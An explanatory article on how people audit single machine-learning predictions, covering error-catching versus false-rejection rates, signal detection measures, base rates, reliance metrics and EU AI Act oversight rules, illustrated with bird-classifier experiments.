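# How people audit individual model predictions: catching errors without rejecting correct outputs

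## What it means to audit a single prediction

Auditing a single prediction means deciding whether one output of a machine-learning model is correct. A person checks the model's answer against the case it concerns, sometimes with the help of a confidence score or an explanation, and either accepts or rejects it. A radiologist does this when software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan, and a caseworker does it when a program assigns a job seeker to a support category. The person can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. Judging their skill requires looking at both, because anyone can avoid the first by rejecting every answer or the second by accepting every answer.

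Researchers often study the task with photographs of birds, because few laypeople can tell similar species apart and the correct species is already known. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a volunteer sees a photograph of a bird, the label "Caspian Tern" and five more photographs, all of Caspian Terns. The volunteer must answer Yes or No to whether the first bird is a Caspian Tern. In this example it is not, although it looks very much like the birds in the other five photographs.

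The photographs shown to volunteers resemble the new picture because the software picks the training photographs of the predicted species that are nearest to it, as measured by the classifier's internal features. A volunteer who does not know that other terns look almost the same has little reason to reject the prediction. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Taesiri et al., 2022) lists the mix-ups that volunteers most often let through. With one of the classifiers, 13 users failed to reject "Caspian Tern" for an Elegant Tern, and 21 failed to reject "Western Gull" for a California Gull.

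Nguyen and colleagues gave another group of volunteers a different set of five photographs, one from each of the five species the classifier ranked most probable. These volunteers rejected more of the wrong labels, but also more of the right ones.

### The four outcomes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here 200 species of bird. It gives every class a probability and predicts the class with the highest probability. The auditor is the person who decides whether to accept or reject that prediction. An auditor can reject a prediction without offering a better answer. For example, the volunteer who says No to "Caspian Tern" need not know what the bird is.

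Since the prediction is either correct or wrong, and the auditor either accepts or rejects it, every audit ends in one of four ways.

| | The auditor accepts | The auditor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction is correct** | Correct acceptance: a Caspian Tern keeps its name | False rejection: the auditor says No to a real Caspian Tern |
| **The prediction is wrong** | Miss: an Elegant Tern passes as a Caspian Tern | Correct rejection: the auditor says No to an Elegant Tern labelled "Caspian Tern" |

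Researchers who study AI advice call it "overreliance" when people accept wrong advice and "underreliance" when they reject correct advice.

Here, a "miss" is any wrong prediction that the auditor accepts. This may confuse medical readers, because in a hospital a miss is usually a disease that nobody found. If software reports a bleed in a healthy brain and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist has committed a miss, even though the software's error is a false positive.

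In the bird experiments, a prediction is correct if it agrees with the species recorded in the dataset, so the experimenter can sort every Yes and No into the table at once. Auditors at work seldom have the right answer on hand. They may not learn whether a prediction about a scan was correct until weeks later, and they may never learn whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

### What the auditor has to go on

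In the simplest version of the task, the auditor sees only the input and the label, and has to judge the label from what they already know about terns. Many systems add a confidence score, which is normally the probability the classifier assigned to its prediction. A heatmap colours the regions of the image that contributed most to the prediction. Similar training examples can be whole photographs, as in the tern case, or small patches called prototypes that the software matches to parts of the new image. A written reason gives the grounds for the prediction in a sentence or a short list. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu, where the doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counted against it.

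Explanations of this sort can contain a lot of detail. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet, a prototype method whose full explanation of a single bird label has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, they removed most of the technical detail before showing the explanations to volunteers. Experiments therefore often test a simplified version of what the method produces.

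Everything on this list except the input comes from the model or from a procedure that probes it, so the auditor has to judge the prediction partly with material from the same model that produced it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer's work as signal detection, in which the person gathers cues until there is enough evidence of a problem to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Each of these steps can fail separately. For example, the mark that distinguishes two tern species may be outside the frame, or a layperson may overlook it, or see it but not know which species it indicates.

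### Three set-ups that studies often mix

In the tern experiment, the auditor sees one prediction and either accepts or rejects it. Two other designs often appear alongside this one in the literature, and results from one design can be applied to another only with some care.

In an answer-first study, the volunteer names the bird unaided, sees the classifier's label, and then gives a final answer. This lets the experimenter observe whether the label changed anyone's mind. But the final answers do not fit neatly into the table above. If a volunteer makes the same mistake as the classifier before seeing its label and keeps that answer, the label did not cause the error. A volunteer who switches to a species that matches neither their first guess nor the label has rejected the prediction but may still be wrong. The design also assumes that people can attempt the task alone, which is hard for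 a layperson choosing among 200 species.

In a pick-the-correct-one study, the volunteer sees several predictions for the same input, each with its explanation, and chooses among them. Kim and colleagues showed four at a time because people who see a single prediction with an explanation tend to believe it, whereas choosing among four forces them to compare. They also hid the class names so that volunteers had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds. The drawback is that a volunteer who picks the wrong option both accepts a wrong prediction and passes over the correct one, so the study can't show which error the explanation encouraged.

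The term "distinction task" is also confusing because it has two meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for their four-way choice, while Nguyen and colleagues use it for the Yes-or-No judgement on one label. The closest task to that judgement in *HIVE* is the "agreement task", in which people see one prediction with its explanation and rate how confident they are in the prediction.

Accuracy scores are easy to misread without knowing how often guessing would be correct. In one four-way test, Kim and colleagues' participants chose correctly about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Nguyen and colleagues' volunteers, who had five photographs of the predicted species, judged 54.55 percent of labels correctly in a Yes-or-No task with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, where guessing yields 50 percent. Kim and colleagues' participants were therefore further above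 chance, despite their lower score.

### One prediction and the whole model

People usually evaluate a classifier by running it on a test set, labelled examples held back from training, and counting how often it is right. The bird classifier in the tern experiment got 88.59 percent of its 5,794 test photographs right and misnamed about 660. This accuracy figure is useful to know before relying on the classifier, and it gives the auditor some idea of how often to expect errors. It doesn't help the auditor judge a single prediction, because it is the same for the photographs the classifier misnamed as for those it got right.

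Experimenters often change the proportion of wrong predictions as well. Nguyen and colleagues drew 300 correctly labelled and 300 wrongly labelled photographs and had each volunteer judge 30, so about half the labels in the study were wrong. On the full test set, roughly one in nine were. Someone as ready to reject labels as the experiment warrants would reject too many correct ones in ordinary use.

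Ribeiro and colleagues gave the field its standard terms for distinguishing trust in a prediction from trust in a model. Trusting a prediction means trusting an individual output enough to act on it, while trusting a model means trusting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. They thought explanations could help with both. A person who must act on one output would get an explanation of that output, and a person who must decide whether to deploy the model would get a selection of explained predictions.

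"Why Should I Trust You?" argues for checking more than a test score because test scores can overstate how well a model works. In one example, a classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out messages. Explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure didn't reveal the problem.

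Suppose an auditor receives one of those messages, correctly labelled "Atheism", with an explanation that highlights "Posting". "Posting" is an absurd reason for the label, so the auditor is right to suspect the model. But the label is correct, and rejecting it would be a false rejection. The explanation can therefore justify lowering model-level trust, the judgement of whether the model as a whole is fit to use, even when the auditor should accept the prediction. An auditor who doesn't separate these two judgements will get one of them wrong.

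Organisations often have different people check individual predictions and monitor the whole system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for declining performance across many cases and retraining the system. The radiologist may also contribute to systemic oversight by reporting patterns of errors to the designer.

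### The legal demand for a human reviewer

Governments have come to treat the human reviewer as a safeguard. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) cite Green's review of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. They also find it ironic that developers build many of these systems to improve on the judgement of human experts, who are then asked to supervise them.

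The European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them interpret the output correctly and decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse it, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers can therefore reject a single prediction. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers the double check disproportionate. Because either person can block a match, this rule lowers the chance of acting on a wrong match but raises the chance of rejecting a correct one.

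These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development.

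Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but has no matching clause about rejecting correct outputs. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, doubts that having a human reviewer achieves much by itself. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. It is hard to tell whether an adviser who accepted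 a classification under these conditions thought it was correct.

The EDPS recommends that systems give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. The same paper lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a flawed assumption, because explanations may clarify routine cases but leave people falsely confident about unusual ones. The recommendation therefore helps only to the extent that explanations make wrong outputs easier to distinguish from correct ones.

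Sterz and colleagues note that people may rely on a system so heavily that they overlook its errors, or trust it so little, or themselves so much, that they override accurate outputs. Gaube and colleagues include the same concern in their account of effective oversight. Their least demanding standard is that the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A harder standard is to detect inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The hardest, which they call synergy, also requires the overseer to leave good outputs alone, so that human oversight does not add risks of its own.

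## How an auditor's performance is measured

Two rates measure an auditor's performance, one for each kind of mistake. Recall on errors (R) is the share of the model's wrong predictions that the auditor rejects. The false rejection rate (F) is the share of its correct predictions that the auditor rejects. Williams (2026) similarly writes in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's court rules on AI-assisted filings, that measuring whether people rely on a tool appropriately requires knowing how often they accept its correct output and how often they catch its incorrect output.

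R is the percentage of wrong predictions that an auditor rejects, and F is the percentage of correct predictions that the auditor rejects. A perfect auditor has an R of 100 percent and an F of zero. An auditor who rejects everything scores 100 percent on both, one who accepts everything scores zero on both, and one who decides by coin toss scores about 50 percent on both. Whenever R equals F, a rejection is no evidence that the prediction was wrong.

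The bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives both rates for two groups of volunteers, named here the same-species group and the five-species group after the photographs each saw beside the label.

| | Same-species group | Five-species group |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 33 | 27 |
| Judgements of wrong labels | 525 | 404 |
| Judgements of correct labels | 465 | 406 |
| Wrong labels rejected (R) | 22.28% | 49.31% |
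| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Correct labels rejected (F) | 9.01% | 20.22% |
| All judgements that were right | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The five-species group caught more than twice the share of errors that the other group did, but it also rejected more than twice the share of correct labels. (The paper's appendix gives the groups as 35 and 25 people, but the numbers of judgements fit 33 and 27.)

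### The precision of rejections

Someone who receives an auditor's rejections will want to know how many of them are justified. The precision of rejections is the share of them that fall on predictions that really are wrong. It depends on R, on F, and on the error base rate, e, which is the share of wrong predictions among those the auditor sees. Of all the predictions, a share eR are wrong and end in rejection, and a share (1 − e)F are correct and end in rejection. So:

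precision of rejections = eR / (eR + (1 − e)F)

If exactly half the labels are wrong, precision is 71 percent in both bird groups. For a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of R to F, and both were about 2.2 times as high in the five-species group as in the same-species group. The five-species group therefore produced more rejections, but a rejection from it was no stronger evidence of an error than one from the same-species group.

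The terms recall and precision come from document search. Williams explains that recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of its selections that are relevant. An organisation can estimate the precision of its auditors' rejections by re-examining only the predictions they rejected. To estimate R and F, it must also check a sample of the predictions they accepted, because those include the errors they missed.

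### Separating discernment from suspicion

When R and F both rise, it is hard to tell by eye whether the auditor has become better at spotting errors or just more willing to reject outputs. Signal detection theory, a model of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, gives a way to separate the two.

The theory assumes that a single number can express how wrong each prediction seems to the auditor. Wrong predictions tend to get higher numbers than correct ones, but the ranges overlap, since a correctly labelled Caspian Tern may look odd in a poor photograph and an Elegant Tern mislabelled as a Caspian may look just like one. The basic version of the theory also assumes that the numbers for correct and wrong predictions each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width. The auditor picks a cut-off and rejects every prediction with a number above it.

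Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the model to people working with automated classifiers and measures d′ in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the auditor cannot tell wrong predictions from correct ones.

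Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but R and F are enough to work out d′. Let z(p) stand for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Put the centre of the correct predictions at 0 and the centre of the wrong ones at d′, and call the cut-off k. A share F of the correct predictions lies above k, which means that k = −z(F). A share R of the wrong predictions lies above it too, which means that k − d′ = −z(R). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

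d′ = z(R) − z(F)

The rejection threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off measured from the midpoint between the two curves, k − d′/2. Substituting for k and d′ gives:

c = −(z(R) + z(F)) / 2

At c = 0, the auditor accepts wrong predictions at the same rate as they reject correct ones. When c is positive, the auditor needs more evidence of error before rejecting a prediction. The auditor rejects more predictions as c falls.

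For the same-species group, z(R) is −0.763 and z(F) is −1.340, so d′ is about 0.58 and c is about 1.05. For the five-species group, z(R) is −0.017 and z(F) is −0.834, so d′ is about 0.82 and c is about 0.43. These figures are calculated from the published rates, since Nguyen and colleagues don't report d′ or c. Neither group was good at the task. If half the labels were wrong and auditors used the best possible threshold, an auditor with a d′ of 0.58 would judge 61 percent correctly and one with a d′ of 0.82 would judge 66 percent correctly, compared with 84 percent for a d′ of 2.

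*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight can reduce a system's risks only if people reliably detect its errors, and they distinguish an overseer's sensitivity to errors from their response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either. For example, a sharper photograph should raise a bird auditor's sensitivity, d′, whereas a fine for every miss should lower c, the measure of response bias, without changing d′. Someone who wants to improve oversight has to know which of the two needs to change.

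Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. But calculating R and F requires sorting outputs into right and wrong. The bird dataset supplies the correct species names, but to judge fairness, the researcher first has to choose a standard, and an output that is fair by one standard may be unfair by another. The same decisions could therefore give an overseer a high d′ under one standard and a d′ near zero under another.

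### Extreme rates and small samples

The formulas fail when an auditor rejects all or none of the wrong predictions, or all or none of the correct ones, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. This happens easily when each person sees only about 15 wrong and 15 correct labels, and even more easily in workplace tests, where a document may contain two or three planted errors.

One remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds one half to the number of rejections and one to the number of predictions before dividing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to both rates in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. *Weighing votes in human-machine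 collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) instead changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

The choice of rule hardly matters with 15 trials, but it matters a lot with two planted errors. If a candidate catches both, the log-linear rule turns the rate into 2.5/3, or 83 percent, and the other rule turns it into 1.5/2, or 75 percent. The z values are 0.97 and 0.67, so the candidate's d′ differs by 0.3 depending on the rule. In practice the log-linear rule also changes F a little. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks for this reason.

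The bird figures avoid infinite values because they pool each group's results. But a d′ computed from average rates generally differs from the average of the individual d′ values, so 0.58 and 0.82 describe the groups and not a typical volunteer. The volunteers varied widely, with a standard deviation in R of 15 percentage points in the same-species group and 17 in the five-species group.

Researchers also cannot tell from a single R and F whether the two bell curves have the same width. If wrong labels produce more varied impressions than correct ones, d′ as calculated here will change with the threshold, even if the auditor's ability to spot errors stays the same. Researchers can check the widths by asking auditors how confident they are in each verdict, which in effect gives an R and F for each of several thresholds.

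### Why accuracy and agreement are not enough

The main result reported is usually the share of audit decisions that are right, which equals eR + (1 − e)(1 − F). In the bird study, this share rose from 54.55 to 64.58 percent, which Nguyen and colleagues present as the benefit of showing several species.

Part of that gap comes from chance differences in the labels each group judged. In the same-species group 53 percent of the labels were wrong, compared with 50 percent in the five-species group, and both groups did worse on wrong labels than on correct ones. If exactly half the labels had been wrong in both groups, the figures would have been 56.6 and 64.5 percent, a gap of about eight points instead of ten.

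Now imagine that the same-species volunteers had become more suspicious and no more discerning. Keep their d′ at 0.58 and lower their c to 0.43, the five-species value. They would reject about 45 percent of the wrong labels and 24 percent of the correct ones, and their accuracy on a balanced set would go from 56.6 to 60.4 percent. That is about half of the eight-point gap, and telling them to be more careful might have achieved it without any new photographs. (The split depends on the order of the steps. Raising d′ first and then lowering c would credit the threshold with nearly two-thirds.)

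The study shows clearly that the five-species photographs made people readier to reject labels. The photographs probably also made people better at telling right labels from wrong ones, but this is much less certain, and the evidence for it is weaker than the headline suggests. A rough calculation from the numbers of judgements puts the fall in c at 0.63 (95 percent interval 0.49 to 0.76) and the rise in d′ at 0.24 (95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.51). These intervals are only a guide, because the calculation treats all the judgements as independent even though each volunteer made 30 of them.

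*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers overseers that are themselves language models and that accept or reject an AI system's recommendations. An overseer's accuracy can change because it distinguishes flawed work better or because it has become more suspicious, and the two call for opposite changes in design. The paper offers two hypotheses about the effect of attaching a long record of the steps behind a recommendation. The record might make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′, or it might make the overseer more suspicious, which would lower c. A researcher could not tell which had happened from an accuracy score alone.

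Accuracy can also stay the same while the pattern of errors changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the conditions, but the threshold, c, did. Compared with people who had no help, c was 0.19 lower among those who saw a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation. Both groups needed less evidence to say the theme was present, so their errors shifted from missing it toward reporting it when it was absent.

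Participants in that experiment were looking for themes, not AI errors, so a lower c means they were readier to find themes rather than more suspicious of the AI. The experiment is good evidence that an interface can shift people's thresholds without measurably changing their accuracy. It provides little evidence about which way an explanation would shift the threshold for rejecting a prediction.

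Agreement, the share of predictions that the auditor accepts, is even less informative. The bird classifier is right 88.59 percent of the time, so a perfect auditor would accept 88.59 percent of its predictions. A person who rejected 11.41 percent of the predictions at random would have the same agreement rate, but only about 80 percent of that person's decisions would be right.

Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, observe that if a test counts only the errors people catch, a candidate can do well by objecting to everything. They include true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors, and a candidate must correct the errors and leave the true statements alone to pass.

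### The same auditors at the classifier's real error rate

The classifier's real error rate is 11.41 percent, far below the 50 percent in the experiment. The table applies the volunteers' published rates to 1,000 labels at that real error rate, assuming that R and F would stay the same. It also includes an auditor who accepts every label.

| Per 1,000 labels | Accept everything | Same-species group | Five-species group |
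|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 0 | 25 | 56 |
| Wrong labels accepted (misses) | 114 | 89 | 58 |
| Correct labels accepted | 886 | 806 | 707 |
| Correct labels rejected | 0 | 80 | 179 |
| Precision of rejections | none made | 24% | 24% |
| Right audit decisions | 88.6% | 83.2% | 76.3% |

Precision falls from 71 to 24 percent in both groups, so about three in four rejected labels would now be correct. The five-species photographs, which raised accuracy by ten points in the experiment, lower it by seven points here. Both groups are less accurate than someone who accepts every label.

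The result reverses even though nobody behaves differently. Correct labels now outnumber wrong ones by nearly eight to one, so the extra false rejections outweigh the extra catches. At these rates, the five-species photographs improve accuracy only when more than about 29 percent of the labels are wrong. Roughly the same share must be wrong before either group is more accurate than accepting every label.

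The table shows how these auditors would perform in ordinary use if their rates from the experiment carried over. Nguyen and colleagues picked both kinds of label at random, so neither should be unusually easy or hard. The greater doubt is whether the volunteers would behave the same way, because people who seldom see an error may search less carefully or reject less often.

### Where the threshold should be

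Counting correct decisions gives a miss and a false rejection the same weight, though they are seldom equally bad. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, missing a bleed on a head scan may matter far more than taking a second look at a healthy scan.

Rejecting outputs is worthwhile when the misses it prevents would do more harm than the false rejections it causes. At 24 percent precision, an auditor makes a little over three false rejections for every error caught, so rejecting is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false rejection. The next table uses the counts above and sets the harm from one false rejection to 1.

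| Total cost per 1,000 labels if a miss costs | Accept everything | Same-species group | Five-species group |
|---|---|---|---|
| as much as a false rejection | 114 | 169 | 237 |
| three times as much | 342 | 347 | 353 |
| ten times as much | 1,140 | 970 | 759 |

At a ratio of three the options are almost level. At ten, the five-species group's suspicion is clearly worth having.

Signal detection theory turns this comparison into a rule for single predictions. An impression of a given strength is more likely to come from a wrong prediction than from a correct one by some factor, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The auditor minimises the expected cost by rejecting whenever that ratio exceeds:

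β = ((1 − e) / e) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

The loss from a false rejection is measured relative to accepting the same correct prediction, and the loss from a miss is measured relative to rejecting the same wrong one. The first factor raises the threshold for rejecting a prediction when errors are rare, and the second lowers it when misses cause large losses. Peh and colleagues give an equivalent formula with a separate value for each of the four outcomes.

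To compare this ideal with an auditor's actual threshold, one needs it on the same scale as c. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is e^(c × d′), where the e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the base rate. The best threshold is therefore:

best c = ln(β) / d′

Some studies, including *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition*, report an auditor's β instead of c. A β above 1 corresponds to a positive c when d′ is positive.

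In the bird experiment, half the labels were wrong and both kinds of mistake were weighted equally, so β is 1 and the best c is 0. Both groups had a higher c, so they were too reluctant to reject under those conditions. At the real error rate, β is 7.76, and the best c is about 3.5 for the same-species group and 2.5 for the five-species group. The volunteers' actual values, 1.05 and 0.43, are far below these, which would make their behavior over-rejection, meaning that they rejected more readily than the base rate and the weights justify.

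If a miss and a false rejection are equally bad, even the best threshold barely improves the accuracy of auditors with so little sensitivity. For a d′ of 0.82, the best c is 2.5. An auditor using it would reject fewer than 2 percent of the wrong labels and make the right decision 88.64 percent of the time, compared with 88.59 percent for accepting everything. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the best c for the same auditor drops to about −0.3, and the five-species volunteers would once again be too reluctant to reject. Whether an auditor is too suspicious therefore depends on the base rate and how bad each mistake is.

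### Overreliance, underreliance and the person's first answer

Research on AI advice uses the terms overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance, as a share of the wrong advice, equals 1 − R, and underreliance, as a share of the correct advice, equals F. The same-species group thus had 78 percent overreliance and 9 percent underreliance, and the five-species group had 51 and 20 percent. If a study divides by all decisions instead, both figures also depend on the share of advice that was wrong, so they aren't comparable with figures from studies where that share differs.

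Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten of them measured how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected incorrect advice, an approach the review calls the traditional view. Critics object that this approach ignores the person's answer before seeing the advice, so it cannot show whether the AI caused a mistake.

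Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that deal with this, and another 10 of the studies use them. Both require an answer-first design because they start from the person's unaided answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the correct answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the correct answer. Neither measure counts cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong.

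RSR and R can differ widely. Suppose a volunteer has to choose between two species of tern and the advice is wrong for 20 photographs. Alone, the volunteer names 8 of the birds correctly and makes the same mistake as the classifier on the other 12. After seeing the advice, the volunteer keeps 6 of the 8 right answers and all 12 of the wrong ones. RSR is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, while R is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. RSR better measures whether the advice led the volunteer astray, but R matters more to anyone who has to use the labels, because it reflects all 14 errors that got through. In a plain accept-or-reject audit like the bird study, the auditor gives no first answer, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

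RAIR and RSR also have to be read together, as R and F do. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was between 0.3 and 32.9 percent higher among people who saw explanations containing examples than among those who saw explanations based on features alone. Their RSR was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower than that of people who saw no explanation. People who became more willing to follow the AI would show this pattern even if they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

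Like accuracy, a single score that combines accepting correct advice with overriding wrong advice can hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

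Raees and Papangelis place the remaining two studies in their review under the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The table lists the three views' labels for cases in which either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
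|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

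In the first row, a person who corrects their own mistake by taking good advice counts as relying appropriately in one view and as over-relying, though beneficially, in another. A reader who compares "over-reliance" across papers without checking the definitions may therefore treat a success in one paper as equivalent to a failure in another.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on how to measure appropriate reliance. The 22 studies they reviewed were the more careful ones, because the review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answers. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies, and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. Twenty studies recruited people without expertise in the task, and about a third simulated the AI.

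Thirteen studies reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance without underreliance. A fall in overreliance alone could mean either that the auditor has improved or that they have started to reject almost everything.

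## What the auditor knows independently of the model

An auditor who knows the subject can work out the answer alone and reject the model's answer whenever the two differ. A radiologist does this by reading the scan before looking at the software's finding. How well this works depends on the auditor's accuracy and on whether the auditor and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Solving the case and comparing answers

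Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as "bleed" and "no bleed", and that the auditor, working alone, is right in a share h of cases. Suppose also that the auditor's errors are independent of the model's, meaning that the auditor is equally likely to be right whether the model is right or wrong.

If the model is wrong, an auditor who gets the case right will disagree with it. An auditor who gets the case wrong will agree with it, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The auditor therefore rejects a share h of the wrong predictions. If the model is right, the auditor disagrees only by making a mistake, which happens in a share 1 − h of cases. So:

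R = h

F = 1 − h

Suppose an auditor is right 85 percent of the time and a model is right 95 percent of the time. Of 1,000 predictions, 50 are wrong. On average, the auditor rejects 42.5 of those and 142.5 of the 950 correct ones. Only about 23 percent of the 185 rejected predictions are actually wrong.

With two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. An auditor who replaces the model's answer at every disagreement ends up with their own answer in every case, so accuracy drops from the model's 95 percent to the auditor's 85 percent. More than half of the rejections are right only if eh > (1 − e)(1 − h). This simplifies to h > 1 − e, which means the auditor (accuracy h) has to be more accurate than the model (error rate e).

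This auditor spots errors fairly well, with a d′ of 2.07, compared with 0.58 and 0.82 for the two groups of bird volunteers. But comparing answers fixes the threshold, c, at zero however rare errors are. When 5 percent of predictions are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct prediction, the best c is 1.42.

The same disagreements seem more useful as a reason to recheck the model's answer than as a reason to replace it automatically. A specialist who rechecked only the 185 disputed cases would see 85 percent of the model's errors while reading less than a fifth of the file.

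With more than two possible answers, the auditor and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. If the model labels an Elegant Tern "Caspian Tern", an auditor who thinks it is a Royal Tern will correctly reject the label. R is then higher than h, while F is still 1 − h. If the auditor replaces every rejected answer with their own, the final accuracy is still h.

### When the auditor and the model make the same mistakes

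Assuming that the auditor and the model make errors independently simplifies the arithmetic, but their errors probably overlap in practice, since a blurred scan is hard for both. The next table keeps the auditor's accuracy at 85 percent (150 mistakes per 1,000 cases) and varies only how many of those mistakes are on cases the model also gets wrong.

| Per 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong | Auditor solves 40% of the model's errors | 85% (independent) | 100% |
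|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 20 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (misses) | 30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 120 | 142.5 | 150 |
| Precision of rejections | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Share of accepted predictions that are wrong | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0% |

Even an auditor who never shares a mistake with the model has a precision of only 25 percent, because all 150 of the auditor's mistakes are then on correct predictions. Shared mistakes do more harm to the predictions the auditor accepts. If errors are independent, a prediction the auditor agrees with has a 0.9 percent chance of being wrong, down from 5 percent. That chance is 3.5 percent if the auditor solves only 40 percent of the cases the model gets wrong, so anyone who treats agreement as strong confirmation will be too confident.

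Data from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) show how large this overlap can be. Thirteen of the 26 participants judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other 13 read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. Everyone answered 16 cases alone and later answered the same cases with a model's prediction and an explanation. The researchers picked the cases so that the model was right on 10 and wrong on 6.

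In the income task, the published counts imply that people working alone were right on 73 percent of the cases the model got right but only 41 percent of those it got wrong. For the biographies, the figures were 68 and 47 percent. The income task had two possible answers, so people who rejected the model whenever it contradicted their first answer would have caught 41 percent of its errors, fewer than the half they would have caught by tossing a coin.

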